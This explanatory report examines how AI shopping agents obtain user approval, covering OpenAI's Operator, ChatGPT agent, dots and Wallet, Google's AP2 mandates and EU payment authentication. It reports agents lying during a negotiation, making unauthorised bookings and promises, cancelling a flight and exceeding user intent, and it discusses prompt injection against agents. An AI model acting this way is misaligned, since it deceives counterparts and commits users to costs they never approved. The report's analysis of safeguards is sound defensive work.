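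The participants were volunteers trading with colleagues, and they rated finished deals in a survey, which isn't quite the same as deciding whether to approve one. But if they didn't notice a poor price when asked directly about fairness, an approval screen showing the same price probably wouldn't have stopped many of them. A buyer needs something to compare a price with to recognise that it is high, whereas she can recognise a duplicate snowboard from memory.

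Approving the final terms also doesn't show people what their agents said while negotiating them. In Project Deal, one employee's agent offered a free day with her dog, and during the discussion an agent falsely claimed to have been busy moving into a new home. The owners went ahead with the day out and no harm was done. In a house sale, an invented detail about the roof could lead to a claim against the seller, even if she had carefully read and approved the price.

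### Commitments before the payment page

A developer who asks for confirmation only at checkout can miss earlier commitments, such as the Davos agent's promise. An offer can also bind before anyone accepts it. In the United States, a merchant who promises in a signed document to keep an offer for goods open generally has to do so for the stated time, up to three months, even if the other side gave nothing in return. An agent that writes "this price is good until 31 May" for a small business may have committed the business to that price for weeks.

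A hold can start to cost money once its deadline passes. A restaurant table is free to reserve and may be free to cancel until the day before, after which the diner owes a fee for not turning up. Direct Message News' *A 23-year-old's AI assistant is now seeking a valuation near Lufthansa's* (2026) reports that an assistant called Instinct made reservations without authorisation and ran up a $200 restaurant no-show fee. According to the same secondary report, it also cancelled a user's flight in the middle of a query. An agent that reserves a table should ask the user for confirmation either before it books or before the free cancellation period ends. The second check is easy to forget because no new action triggers it.

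Statements of intent are harder to classify. "We're planning to take the room" may have no legal effect, but the hotel might turn another group away because of it. Whether an agent's acceptance binds its user is a question of contract law. The Davos organisers did not need to settle that question to make the agent's promise expensive, because they controlled entry to an event that Heyneman wanted to attend.

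Some messages harm the user without committing them to anything, such as an email that tells a landlord the highest rent a tenant would pay. In Project Deal, an agent looking for a bicycle began by announcing that it could spend up to $100. This revealed little because everyone in that market had the same budget, but it is still best to keep a buyer's maximum price out of messages.

### Ways to keep a negotiation open

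The simplest safeguard is to include a phrase such as "subject to Mr Heyneman's approval" in every message that discusses terms. English courts, for example, usually read "subject to contract" as meaning that neither side is committed until they sign. The drawback is that the seller isn't committed either, so he may sell to somebody else overnight, and he has less reason to make his best offer to a buyer who can't close. The wording also strengthens the buyer's bargaining position somewhat, because the seller can't pressure an agent into a concession that only its owner can make. But if the agent writes "Great, we have a deal" two messages later, that can lead to a dispute over whether the condition still applies. Having software attach the phrase automatically is safer than relying on the agent to include it.

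An agent can also collect quotes without accepting any. This takes little effort and leaves the choice to a person, but quotes expire, and suppliers learn to recognise a buyer who only asks for quotes. MIT Sloan Management Review's *Procurement in the Age of Automation* notes that suppliers without an existing contract often suspect buyers of using automated negotiations only to push down the current supplier's price. A supplier who suspects this has little reason to offer a good price.

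Refundable holds solve the problem of expiring quotes, but they risk fees and missed deadlines. They suit an agent that records the cancellation deadline and asks its user for a decision well before then. Sellers limit holds, as American Airlines does with duplicate holds on fares. Holding five hotel rooms to choose one also keeps four from other guests.

The strictest safeguard is to give the agent no authority to sign or accept. This works best when the agent is technically unable to do so and the other side knows it. If the restriction appears only in a private prompt, the other side has no warning and may reasonably believe that the agent can speak for its user. If a price limit is published, the other side can aim for it. Fortune (2024) described social media users comparing who could get the biggest discount out of a retailer's negotiating chatbot. If an agent says it can agree to up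 to $400, the price will tend to be $400, so it is better to announce that the agent cannot accept anything than how much it may accept.

Requiring a signature adds proportionally more delay to a fast negotiation than to a slow one. In Walmart's Canadian trial, waiting a day for a signature would have added about 9% to the average of 11 days, but in Kasbah's card market the wait would have lasted about a thousand times as long as the bargaining. The number of agreements also matters. Pactum's software can run 2,000 negotiations at once for Walmart. If each took 11 days and 68% succeeded, about 124 agreements a day would need a signature, and reading them at five minutes each would take more than ten hours. A company could pay for that time, have a manager read only the larger contracts, or let the manager sign them all without reading them.

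## ChatGPT's purchase confirmations, 2025 to 2026

In 2025 and 2026, OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, released several products that could buy things for their users. The first relied mainly on training the agent to ask the user before paying. The latest doesn't give the agent a means of payment until the user passes a face or fingerprint check.

### Operator: ask, watch or refuse

In January 2025, OpenAI released a research preview of Operator, an agent that used websites by looking at the screen and controlling a mouse and keyboard. OpenAI's *Operator System Card* (2025), a report on the product's risks and safeguards, distinguishes the user's goals (tasks) from the steps the agent takes to reach them (actions). OpenAI rated both by how much harm they could do and how easily someone could reverse a bad result.

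In the card's example, Operator could search for shoes and go to the checkout page by itself, but it had to get the user's approval before completing the purchase, because buying the wrong pair would inconvenience the user. It also had to ask before sending an email or deleting a calendar event, even though neither costs money.

OpenAI wanted closer supervision on some websites, such as email services, than a single question provides, so Operator ran there in "watch mode", pausing whenever the user became inactive or left the page. This ensures that the user is present but not that she is paying attention. OpenAI also trained Operator to refuse some tasks, including banking transactions and buying or selling stocks. The system card gives a large transfer to the wrong party as an example of a severe mistake, whereas a shopper can usually return a pair of shoes. In tests, Operator refused 94%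 of the tasks it was supposed to refuse.

OpenAI tested Operator without safeguards on 100 prompts resembling everyday uses such as shopping and managing email. Operator made 13 errors, eight of which a user could have undone within minutes. In the five more serious errors, it sent an email to the wrong person, twice wrongly removed labels from batches of emails, put the wrong date on a medication reminder and ordered the wrong food. Only the food order involved a payment, so a rule to ask before spending would not have applied to the other four.

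OpenAI then tested Operator with its safeguards on 607 tasks covering 20 categories of risky action. Average confirmation recall was 92%, and the company estimated that confirmations reduced the risk from mistakes by about 90%. The two figures are so close that the estimate seems to assume users catch every error they are asked to confirm, which is optimistic. If users spotted errors at the same rate as the reviewers in Hossain and colleagues' study, who caught between 45% and 76% of unsafe requests, 92% recall would stop only 41% to 70% of errors.

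### ChatGPT agent: a perfect score for asking

In July 2025, OpenAI combined Operator with a research tool to create ChatGPT agent, which had access to sources such as the user's email and stored files. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025) puts the agent's overall confirmation recall at 91.0%, close to the 90.8% and 92.1% for two versions of Operator. Recall was higher for actions OpenAI considered critical. The agent asked for confirmation in 100% of tests before completing a financial transaction or changing permissions, such as those on a shared document, and in 99.9% before sending a high-stakes message.

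OpenAI added that 91.0% understates the true recall, because a large fraction of the apparent failures were false negatives, where the test marked the agent down although it had done nothing wrong. The company didn't give the exact fraction. If it was half, the true recall was about 95.5%.

The 100% recall for financial transactions means that the agent asked for confirmation whenever it should have, but the score would be the same if every user approved without reading the details. Recall also doesn't count unnecessary questions, so an agent that asked before every click would score 100%, although its user would probably soon stop reading the questions.

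In OpenAI's tests, ChatGPT agent refused high-stakes financial tasks, such as transfers between accounts, 89% of the time, compared with 92% and 98% for the two versions of Operator. It would presumably still have asked for confirmation before many of the tasks it didn't refuse, given how reliably it asked before financial transactions. But OpenAI measured refusals and confirmations in separate tests, so the results don't show how many transfers the agent would have made without asking.

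Watch mode remained for sensitive sites. Once the agent was logged in to an email or bank account through its visual browser, for the rest of the task it paused whenever the user became inactive or left the conversation.

Confirmations also came to serve as a defence against prompt injection, in which someone plants instructions in a web page or email in the hope that an agent will follow them. Without the product's other defences, the model resisted in only 67% of tests where the attack required the agent to fetch private information. A confirmation prompt may work fairly well against an injected purchase, since a user should notice an order she never requested more easily than a wrong date on one she did. It doesn't help if the attack leads the agent to type her address into a form and the agent doesn't treat that as needing confirmation.

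### Instant Checkout and the limits of a token

Two months later, OpenAI's *Buy it in ChatGPT* (2025) introduced Instant Checkout, a narrower way to shop that let US users buy some of the products ChatGPT showed in the chat. At first, they could buy only from US sellers on Etsy, a marketplace for handmade and vintage goods. The user tapped "Buy" and confirmed the order, shipping and payment details. ChatGPT then passed the order to the merchant, who either declined it or accepted it and took the payment.

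Users had fewer possible errors to catch at confirmation than they did when Operator made a purchase, because they had chosen the product themselves and each purchase could contain only one item. They could still pick the wrong size, but the software couldn't send them to the checkout with a product they had never seen.

Operator's training made unauthorised payments less likely. Instant Checkout had a further safeguard that limited how much such a payment could cost and did not depend on the model's behaviour. ChatGPT paid with an encrypted token that the user had authorised for a specific merchant and amount. The token would not cover a larger payment or a payment to anyone else.

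Press reports in March 2026 said that OpenAI was withdrawing Instant Checkout. Axios' *Visa plugs OpenAI into payments infrastructure* (2026) reported that the feature had struggled, and Fortune (2026) noted that it worked only with selected merchants.

In May, OpenAI began letting some American subscribers connect their bank accounts to ChatGPT. According to Quartz (2026), the connection is read-only, so ChatGPT can analyse balances, spending and debts but cannot move money. This is a stricter safeguard than training a model to refuse transfers, because it works even when the model fails to refuse. ChatGPT agent failed to refuse about one high-stakes financial task in nine.

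The June agreement with Visa, by contrast, was meant to let agents pay at many more shops. Axios reported that when the companies announced the agreement, they did not yet know exactly what users would see. According to Fortune, Visa expected people to approve most purchases at first, after a notification from the agent. Axios also described a possible later use in which OpenAI's Codex coding agents buy computing services by themselves within limits set by the user.

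### Rules that developers and users can change

Until early 2026, OpenAI trained its models to follow a single policy on when to ask users for confirmation. It trained GPT-5.4 Thinking, released in March 2026, to follow written policies supplied with its other instructions instead. The *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026) explains that OpenAI's own policy covers high-risk actions, and that developers who build on the model can add rules for their own products.

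OpenAI can therefore correct a bad rule quickly, without training a new model. A developer of accounting software could require approval for every change to an invoice, while a developer whose agent only tests dummy shops could let it check out without approval. But confirmation now depends partly on how well the developer has written the rules. OpenAI said the model could also follow rules set by individual users, but it did not offer users this option in March.

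The same card lists "requesting unnecessary confirmations" under deception, among the faults that OpenAI checks for in its models. This check partly covers what recall does not measure.

OpenAI also improved its confirmation test and ran it on older models for comparison. The table combines these results with those in OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (July 2026).

| Model | Financial transactions | High-stakes messages | General confirmations |
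|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 Thinking | 100% | 100% | 94% |
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 99% | 99% | 91% |
| GPT-5.4 Thinking | 100% | 100% | 94% |
| GPT-5.5 | 100% | 98% | 94% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 98% | 99% | 93% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 98% | 98% | 94% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 100% | 99% | 93% |

The test changed, so these scores are not comparable with those of 2025, and GPT-5.6 Sol's 98% does not mean that OpenAI's agents had become worse at asking for confirmation since ChatGPT agent scored 100%. The two-point gap between Sol and GPT-5.5 could be chance, since the results don't include the number of test cases. It is clearer that the scores barely improved while the models became more capable in other ways. Luna, the cheapest of the three GPT-5.6 models, did slightly better on financial transactions than Sol, OpenAI's flagship at the time. In coding tests, OpenAI found that GPT-5.6 was more likely than GPT-5.5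 to go beyond what the user intended, though it rarely did.

A score of 98% is rather low for a safeguard on payments, even though it is high for a test. If that rate held in ordinary use, someone whose agent made 50 purchases a year could expect about one to go through without the agent asking for confirmation.

In September 2026, OpenAI launched dots, personal agents that keep working in the background on their own cloud computers, and let users set their own rules for them. OpenAI's *How we build safety, security, and privacy into dots* (2026) lists these "Custom Rules" and a separate check before a dot acts. According to InfoCity's *OpenAI представила dots* (2026), a Russian report on the launch, users can set limits and choose what triggers a mandatory confirmation, while critical actions such as changing an account password always require a person.

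Watch mode pauses the agent whenever the user looks away, so it would be a poor fit for one that works overnight. InfoCity reports that a user can open the dot's screen at any time to see what it is doing, which helps someone who already suspects a problem. But a sleeping user won't look, so the choice of which actions trigger a confirmation matters more than it did for Operator.

### ChatGPT Wallet

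OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT Wallet* (2026) announced the company's next payment method on 13 November. OpenAI built the wallet with American Express, Mastercard and Visa and first offered it in the United States to dots users with ChatGPT's Pro subscription. By December it was also available there on the cheaper Plus plan, according to OpenAI's *Bringing dots to more people in ChatGPT*.

The user saves a card once and asks her dot to find something. When the dot is ready to pay, she sees the merchant, the items, the total cost and the selected card, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI launches ChatGPT Wallet, allowing AI agents to shop and pay*. Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Introduces ChatGPT Wallet With Visa, Mastercard, Amex* adds that the details can also include shipping and the terms of any recurring payment. Showing recurring terms is useful because the first month of a subscription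 can look like a small one-off purchase.

She then approves the purchase with a security check such as a fingerprint or face scan. The payment network creates a token only after this check; the token is a substitute card with its own number, security code and expiry date (ETV Bharat, *OpenAI Launches ChatGPT Wallet That Allows AI Agents To Pay For You*, 2026). Neither the dot nor the shop receives the real card details.

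This order of events removes a weakness of the earlier agents. A model that failed to request confirmation in 2% of cases could have completed those purchases with a card it already had access to. With Wallet, it would reach the payment page without a way to pay. As long as the dot pays through Wallet, whether the user sees a purchase no longer depends on the model's confirmation recall.

Other commitments can still bypass the Wallet screen. A dot could promise money in an email, as the agent did in the Davos case, or reserve a restaurant table that carries a no-show fee. With the user's approval, it can also log in to websites with her saved passwords. If she has stored a card on a shopping site, the dot might in principle be able to order there without using Wallet. In these cases she relies on the model to request her approval, on her own rules and on OpenAI's separate check. OpenAI gives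 the example of a dot that drafts an email and waits for approval before sending it.

The approval screen's usefulness also depends on how well it describes the purchase. If the traveller's dot has picked June instead of May, the merchant, total and card are all correct, so she can catch the error only if the item line includes the date.

Each approval records what the user allowed the dot to buy, which would help her in a dispute if the shop charged her for something else.

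A user may also think she has a ticket when she doesn't. Hindustan Times notes that approving the payment doesn't necessarily mean the order went through, so customers should look for the retailer's own confirmation. The bank may decline the payment, or the shop's fraud filter may reject an order placed by software. A failed order for a kettle means a short delay, but a traveller who finds out a day later that her booking failed may have to pay a higher fare.

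### Approving purchases in advance

According to ETV Bharat, OpenAI plans to change its confirmation rules again by letting users approve purchases in advance within a spending limit, a product category or a period of time. The plan includes stronger safeguards, such as biometric checks and clear records. The first release had none of these features. A signed mandate could record such limits in a form that others can verify.

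The case for this change gets stronger as agents improve. The test from the first section illustrates this, again assuming a reviewer who catches half of the errors. If 13% of purchases are wrong, which was Operator's rate for errors of all kinds in its early trial, asking is worthwhile whenever an error would cost more than about $10. If only one purchase in 200 is wrong, the threshold rises to about $279. At that error rate, it would make sense for a dot to buy groceries without asking but to stop before buying the $400 flight.

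How well a limit protects the user depends on how it is defined. With a limit of $50 per purchase, 20 bad purchases could cost her $1,000, while a limit of $200 per month caps her monthly loss at $200 however many mistakes the dot makes. Limiting purchases to a category protects her less, because permission to buy groceries would still allow an order for 40 kilograms of rice. A time limit mainly protects people who forget that they gave permission.

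Outside payments, dots were less likely by December to request permission that the user had already given, according to OpenAI, though they still checked before important actions. This saves people from pointless questions, but the dot has to judge how far an earlier permission extends. For example, a user might tell her dot on Monday to move a dental appointment if her schedule changes. If the dot moves it on Friday without asking and incurs a late-cancellation fee, it has followed her instruction but charged her a fee she probably hadn't agreed to.

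### Rivals, and shops that refuse agents

Meta's Muse agent similarly requires a security check for each consumer purchase, according to Engadget's *You can now tempt fate and give your banking information to ChatGPT* (2026).

Mastercard has announced a more permissive arrangement for businesses. In Fortune's example, a coffee shop that wants to advertise a launch authorises an agent to buy services from web and advertising providers and assemble the campaign. The owner approves the project as a whole, while a Muse user approves each item.

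The difference makes some sense because a campaign can involve dozens of small purchases, and an owner who had to approve each one would save little time by using an agent. But money spent on showing people the wrong advertisement can't be recovered, whereas a shopper can often return a jacket. The coffee shop's owner therefore needs a low overall budget, or a chance to review the advertisement before it runs, more than a prompt for every payment.

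A user's approval is also no use if the seller blocks her agent. Delta, United and Amazon bar shopping agents from making purchases, according to Engadget, so a traveller who found her $400 fare on United would have to book it herself. Financial Express reported that Amazon blocked Muse soon after its release, citing privacy and security, while promoting its own agent, Alexa. People have been slow to order through agents even where sellers allow it. Muse has more than 10 million users, but DoorDash and Uber have reported relatively few orders from AI agents.

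## Signed mandates in the Agent Payments Protocol

A shop that receives an order from an AI agent usually has to rely on the agent's account of what the user wanted. In September 2025, Google published the Agent Payments Protocol (AP2), a set of technical rules that lets shops and payment companies check this account by requiring the agent to back up its order with a signed mandate. Google has since donated the protocol to the FIDO Alliance, an industry body for authentication standards. Lumar (2026), a software vendor that tracks such standards, listed early pilots of AP2 in July but no verified production deployment outside Google.

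A digital signature is a code that software computes from some data and a secret key. Anyone with the matching public key can check that the secret key produced the code and that nobody has changed the data since.

Suppose that on 1 June a shopper tells her agent to buy a particular model of walking shoe in size 9 from Hill Street Shoes, for under $100 and within a week.

### Two mandates, each open or closed

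The current specification, AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)*, uses separate mandates for the purchase and the payment. A checkout mandate shows the shop that the agent may buy certain items, and a payment mandate shows the companies handling the payment that the agent may pay for them.

Either mandate can be open or closed. An open mandate sets limits, such as a maximum price and a list of acceptable shoes. A closed mandate covers one exact cart or payment, such as a specific pair in size 9 or $94 from a specific card. A user who signs closed mandates gives confirmation, and one who signs open mandates gives advance authorisation.

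In the first version of AP2, a cart mandate recorded the exact items and price that the user had approved, much like today's closed checkout mandate. An intent mandate recorded instructions for a purchase to be made in the user's absence, and the two open mandates now serve this purpose. The current payment mandate authorises the payment itself, whereas the original was mainly used to inform card networks and banks that an agent was involved and whether the user was present.

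The change also affected what the mandates contain. An intent mandate could include the agent's understanding of the request in ordinary language, along with conditions such as whether the purchase had to be refundable. A description like "comfortable shoes for a walking holiday" conveys more of what the shopper wants than a product number does, but only a person or another AI model can judge whether a pair of shoes fits it. Version 0.2 requires conventional, predictable code to make every check, so its standard limits use values that such code can compare, such as product numbers, shop names, amounts and dates.

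### When the user is present

The agent fills a cart at Hill Street Shoes, and the shop signs a description of the finished cart. The agent then chooses one of the shopper's cards from her credential provider, such as a digital wallet, which holds her payment details.

Next, the agent drafts the two closed mandates and passes them to what AP2 calls a trusted surface, a screen controlled by conventional code with no AI model involved. The screen can belong to a wallet, a phone's operating system or the agent's own app. It shows the shopper the cart and the payment, checks her identity, for instance with a fingerprint, and asks for her consent. If she agrees, it signs both mandates with her key.

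AP2's *Flow Examples* sets out the remaining steps, which are mostly checks. The credential provider verifies the payment mandate and creates a payment token. The agent sends the token and the checkout mandate to the shop, which compares the mandate with the current cart and starts the payment. The shop's payment processor verifies the payment mandate and checks that it belongs to this cart. Finally, the processor and the shop each send back a signed receipt.

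As with ChatGPT Wallet, the agent has nothing to pay with until the user approves. The specification acknowledges that an ordinary checkout page could provide much of this protection, because the user sees the final cart there too. The mandates are more useful for purchases in which the user doesn't see the final cart.

### When the user is absent

If the shopper doesn't want to wait for a price drop herself, she can sign open mandates on 1 June and leave the purchase to the agent. The agent drafts the mandates, so it has to translate her request into limits that the shop and the payment companies can check.

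| Her request | Standard limit | What the limit doesn't cover |
|---|---|---|
| This model in size 9 | List of acceptable product numbers | Whether the shoes fit |
| From Hill Street Shoes | List of allowed shops and payees | Whether the shop takes returns |
| Under $100 | Maximum payment of $99.99 | Whether the price is a good one |
| Within a week | Latest payment date, or expiry of the mandate | When the shoes arrive |

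AP2's *Checkout Mandate* defines only two standard limits, one for shops and one for items. Its sample mandate is for a size 9 shoe, but the size has no separate field and appears only at the end of a long product number. The item's title is "SuperShoe Limited Edition Gold", so a user shown only the title would be asked to approve the shoe without seeing its size.

The limits on payment are more varied. AP2's *Payment Mandate* lists limits on the amount, payee, card and payment date, as well as on repeat purchases within a total budget. The maximum applies to the final payment, so with a $100 maximum, shoes at $92 with $9 for delivery would be refused. The draft defines amounts in whole cents, but one example gives a maximum of 100.50, which a program following the definition would read as about a dollar.

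Once the shopper approves the limits, the trusted surface signs the open mandates with her key. The mandates contain the agent's public key, so a thief who copied them couldn't use them without the agent's private key.

On 6 June, the total price falls to $94. The shop signs a cart, and the agent drafts the closed mandates and signs them with its own key. The agent sends the open and closed payment mandates to the credential provider, which checks the payment against every limit before it issues a token. The shop likewise checks the cart against the open checkout mandate. The items must match exactly, so the agent can't add another item. The payment processor then verifies the payment mandates and their link to the cart.

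If the shop or the credential provider can't tell whether the purchase meets a limit, it can return an error that brings the shopper back to approve the closed mandates herself. The shop may also decide that her instructions are too vague. The protocol's first version gave the example of a user who wants two concert tickets as close to the stage as possible for up to $1,000, when three sets of seats qualify. The seller could ask her to choose or sell her the cheapest. Google left this decision to sellers and expected them to weigh lost sales against returns and unhappy customers, so a shop that refuses returns has less reason to ask.

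The agent must also not try a second cart under the same open mandates until it has received a signed rejection of the first. Otherwise, the shopper could buy the same item twice. Giving this duty to the agent is a little odd, because AP2's *Security and Privacy Considerations* assumes that nobody can currently prevent prompt injection and that every agent is therefore a potential attacker. Payment companies may reject overlapping mandates, but they don't have to. A careful developer would keep the agent's signing key in conventional code that blocks a second signature.

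The risk also grows the longer an open mandate lasts. The specification recommends that open mandates expire as soon as the task allows, and its sample mandates last an hour. The shopper's mandates have to last a week, so somebody who took control of her agent on the third day would still have four days to misuse them.

### Why the payment must match the cart

If the shopper's approval covered only a payment of $94 to Hill Street Shoes, her agent could show her the right shoes, obtain the approval and then use it to buy a different pair at the same price. The bank would have no reason to object, because the shop and the amount would match what she approved.

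AP2 ties the shopper's approval to one version of the cart with a hash, a short fingerprint that software computes from the shop's signed cart. If anyone changes an item's size from 9 to 8, the fingerprint changes too. Both closed mandates contain the same fingerprint, and the shop must check that it matches the latest version of the cart. If the shop raises the price from $94 to $97 after the shopper approves it, her approval is no longer valid.

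Open mandates need a different link, because the cart doesn't exist yet when the user signs. The open payment mandate contains a fingerprint of the open checkout mandate, so the agent can't use the shopper's $99.99 limit for shoes to buy something else.

This arrangement also protects her privacy, since the payment companies can verify the link without seeing what she bought. The specification requires some randomness in the fingerprint so that nobody can identify a cart by computing the fingerprints of likely orders. But a company that sees only the fingerprint can't notice that the shoes are the wrong size. Only the shop checks the items, and it wants to make the sale. If it accepted a cart outside the limits, however, the signed mandates would show this in a dispute.

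### A purchase within every limit

The shopper asked for the shoes within a week because she was going on a walking holiday on 9 June. The agent treated the week as a deadline for payment and bought them on 6 June. The product number, shop and price all matched what she had authorised. But the shop took ten days to deliver, so the shoes arrived a week after she left, and she couldn't return them because they were sale items.

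Nobody broke a rule, and no check failed. The shopper could have prevented this when she signed the limits, but only by noticing that they contained a payment date and no delivery date, and a missing item is hard to notice. She would have had a better chance of catching the omission if she had approved the final cart instead, because the specification's sample cart includes the shipping and return policies.

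AP2 lets developers add new limits, such as one on the delivery date, if someone defines their format and exactly how to check them. A shop whose software doesn't recognise a limit must treat it as failed, and the shopper can then return and decide for herself. This is sensible, but fewer shops can complete the order while she is away if the mandate contains many unusual limits.

The agent might also get the limits themselves wrong. If it lists the product number for a men's size 9, which is roughly a women's 10.5 in the United States, the mandate authorises the wrong shoe and forbids the right one, and every later check enforces that mistake.

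The limits are still useful. AP2's security document argues that they bound the worst outcome when an agent chooses badly, and this is largely true for a single purchase. The shopper lost $94 and could not have lost more than $99.99. With a repeat mandate and a $1,000 budget, she could have lost up to $1,000.

### What a signature proves

A valid signature shows that a particular key signed particular data, but the key may not belong to the user. AP2 lets the agent's provider sign on the user's behalf after the provider's own trusted surface has recorded her approval. The sample open mandates work this way and carry the label "agent-provider-key-1". If the user later denied approving the shoes, such a signature would show only that the provider had recorded an approval. The provider must prevent the agent from accessing the key, but it still has an interest in the outcome of the dispute.

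The signature also doesn't prove what was on the screen. AP2's *Agent Payments Protocol Documentation* includes an example request for a wallet to approve the purchase of an adult Holland Lop rabbit for $150. The agent supplies both a table for the user to read and, separately, the mandates for the wallet to sign. A wallet that displayed the table without comparing it with the mandates could show the user the rabbit purchase while signing mandates for a different one. That would break AP2's rules, which require the trusted surface to display the content of the mandates, but the shop would still receive a valid signature.

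Even a perfect screen cannot ensure that the user reads it. A fingerprint given half a second after the screen appears produces a signature as valid as one given after a minute of careful comparison. The specification says that verified mandates can serve as evidence of "what the user, and each role saw", but they are more accurately evidence of what a properly working screen showed the user. They do not establish that the user understood it, and understanding is harder with open mandates because the user has to imagine which bad purchases the limits would allow.

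The list of possible disputes in the protocol's first version includes a case where an agent picks blue shoes instead of red and the user approves them. The signed mandate then helps the shop prove that the user agreed to the purchase, but it doesn't correct the agent's error. The documentation is therefore too optimistic in citing signed proof of the user's intent as what stops an agent from "hallucinating" and buying the wrong thing.

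Signatures are much better at showing that a purchase was changed or never approved. If the shopper signed for $94 and the shop charged $940, she could prove it. A shop can also refuse an agent that has no mandate, which would stop some purchases the user never requested.

### Three related systems

Mastercard's Verifiable Intent, developed with Google, takes a similar approach. It links the customer's identity, her instructions and the resulting purchase in one tamper-resistant record, and shares with each company only the parts that company needs. It therefore has the same weakness as AP2 when the recorded instructions leave out something the customer cared about.

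American Express has added an Intent Intelligence Framework to the developer tools it presented in April 2026, according to Inc. Russia. The system records which shop the agent may use, how much it may spend and what features the product must have. The customer confirms her identity and approves these conditions. American Express then issues an identifier and a token containing the main limits, which the agent exchanges for substitute card details.

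American Express gives the example of a customer who asks for white Nike trainers in size 9 and an agent that picks Adidas by mistake. The company says it could stop the payment before any money moves, but it would need to know what is in the cart. Card payment data often includes only the shop and the amount, so American Express would depend on the agent or the shop to describe the item correctly. The customer gets a check by someone other than the seller, but has to give American Express more information about her shopping.

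The Legal Context Protocol covers choices an agent makes within its limits. PYMNTS, a payments news site, gives the example of a customer who asks for a holiday costing less than $3,000. Her agent can choose the airline, accept a non-refundable fare, add travel insurance and split the trip into several charges without asking her again. The protocol records the terms the seller offered and the ones the agent accepted. It also halts high-value or unfamiliar purchases until a person approves them.

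This adds confirmation to advance authorisation where it is most likely to be worthwhile. Its effectiveness depends heavily on how "high-value" and "unfamiliar" are defined. If the threshold were $1,000 per charge, an agent that split a $2,900 holiday into four payments might never reach it. The walking shoes would probably also go through without confirmation, because they cost little and the shopper had named the shop herself. The record would at least show that the agent accepted a sale without returns, a condition the AP2 limits never mentioned.

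It isn't clear how many people want agents to buy things in their absence. PYMNTS reports that only 23% of American consumers trust AI to handle payments. In an American Express survey, 66% of Americans said they might use agents within a year to find the best prices, but that doesn't require letting an agent make the purchase.

### Who bears the loss

The current AP2 specification leaves liability and dispute handling to others. The first version offered a non-binding guide, and each payment network was expected to write its own rules. Under the guide, losses should usually fall on the user, the merchant or the card issuer, and on the agent only if one of its crucial decisions was wrong. Since an agent has no money, its supplier would presumably bear that loss.

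If the shopper approves the wrong shoes herself, the signed cart is evidence against her, and she will probably have to rely on the shop's return policy. If her agent pays $130 in her absence, the open mandate shows that the payment exceeded the limit. She has a strong case, because the credential provider should have refused the payment. That is a good reason to make the provider or the agent's supplier bear the loss.

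The case of the late shoes is harder. The open and closed mandates agree, so comparing them reveals no error. The shopper would probably bear the loss, and PYMNTS notes that retailers such as Target already treat an agent's choices as the customer's own. The shopper could argue that the supplier's software misread "within a week" and that only the supplier can fix this. But the standard mandates in version 0.2 have no field for her original words. To prove what she asked for, she would need a record of her conversation with the agent, and the supplier may have the only copy.

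American Express has promised to cover cardholders for agents' mistakes. This is better for customers than an argument over signatures, and it gives the company a financial reason to stop wrong purchases before they go through. The promise's value depends on what counts as a mistake. If American Express compares the purchase only with the recorded conditions, the Adidas trainers should count as a mistake, but Nikes that arrive after the holiday may not. The company told Inc. Russia's source that it had not yet seen a rise in disputes over agents' purchases, so the promise has probably cost it little so far.

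## Approval of bank payments: customer authentication and Citibank's two errors

Banks asked people to approve payments long before AI agents could shop, and there are good records of how well this works. European banks must report fraudulent payments to the authorities, including whether the customer proved their identity first. When an approval inside a bank goes badly wrong, a court or regulator sometimes publishes a detailed account of what each person did. These records suggest that confirmation is fairly good at keeping strangers out of an account but much worse at stopping mistakes by authorized users.

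### Two factors and a code for one payment

EU law generally requires strong customer authentication when a customer pays electronically. She has to prove who she is with at least two of something she knows (such as a password), something she has (such as her phone), and something she is (such as her fingerprint). The two must be independent, so that a thief who learns her password still lacks her phone. The UK adopted the same basic rules as an EU member and has kept them, with some changes to the details.

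For online payments, a further requirement called dynamic linking limits her approval to one payment. The bank shows her the amount and the payee, and her approval generates a code that works only for that amount and that payee. If she approves €400 to an airline and malware then changes the payee to a criminal's account, the code is no longer valid. But the code covers nothing else, so it can't reveal that her agent picked a flight in June instead of May. (Mandates that include the cart, as in AP2, try to fill this gap.)

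Banks may skip the check for payments that are small, routine or unlikely to be fraudulent. The exemptions cover contactless payments in shops, small online payments, parking and transport fares, some repeat payments, payments to people or businesses on the customer's approved list, and transfers between the customer's own accounts. Companies can use their own secure payment systems instead of the check. A bank with a low fraud rate can also exempt an online payment of up to €500 if its software rates the risk as low, so a €400 ticket might go through without anyone asking the traveller. A bank that uses an exemption is liable if the payment was unauthorised.

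Payments that a merchant starts, such as a monthly subscription charge, fall outside the requirement. The customer authenticates when she gives the merchant permission, and the merchant then collects each payment without her. This form of advance authorisation could also allow agents to make payments. The Czech news site iDNES.cz points out that EU law requires the payer's consent and strong authentication but doesn't require a person to approve every payment. In Czech shops, however, customers have to verify the payment themselves, even when an AI assistant has filled the cart.

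### Fraud with and without authentication

Payment fraud in the European Economic Area (the EU, Iceland, Liechtenstein and Norway) came to €4.2 billion in 2024, according to the European Banking Authority and European Central Bank's *2025 Report on Payment Fraud* (2025). That was 17% more than in 2023 but only about €2 in every €100,000 paid.

| Type of payment, 2024 | Fraud in every €100,000 paid |
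|---|---|
| Credit transfers | €1 |
| All card payments | €33 |
| Card payments in person | €7 |
| Card payments made remotely, mostly online | €91 |
| Remote card payments exempted as low-risk (second half of the year) | €80 |
| Remote card payments started by the merchant (second half of the year) | €120 |

Customers authenticated themselves for 77% of the value of electronic credit transfers and 64% of the value of card payments. They did so for only 40% of the number of card payments, mostly because people tap their cards in shops.

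For card payments within the area, the fraud rate was twice as high without strong authentication as with it. When the merchant's payment company was outside the area, where the law may not require authentication, the rate without it was three times as high by value and four times as high by number of payments. For credit transfers, the fraud rate was higher among authenticated transfers than among exempt ones, though both rates were very low.

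According to the EBA and ECB, authenticated credit transfers have a higher fraud rate because banks exempt the safest transfers, such as those between a customer's own accounts, and authenticate the larger and riskier ones. The higher rate therefore does not show that authentication causes fraud.

The card figures have the same problem, though it is harder to say which way it distorts them. Banks exempt online purchases that look safe, which makes authentication seem less useful than it is. But the authenticated payments also include many card-and-PIN payments in shops, where fraud is rare anyway, and this makes authentication seem more useful than it is. Thieves may also respond to the check. If those who can't pass it at one shop go to another that skips it, the gap in fraud rates between authenticated and unauthenticated payments widens, although the total amount of fraud stays the same.

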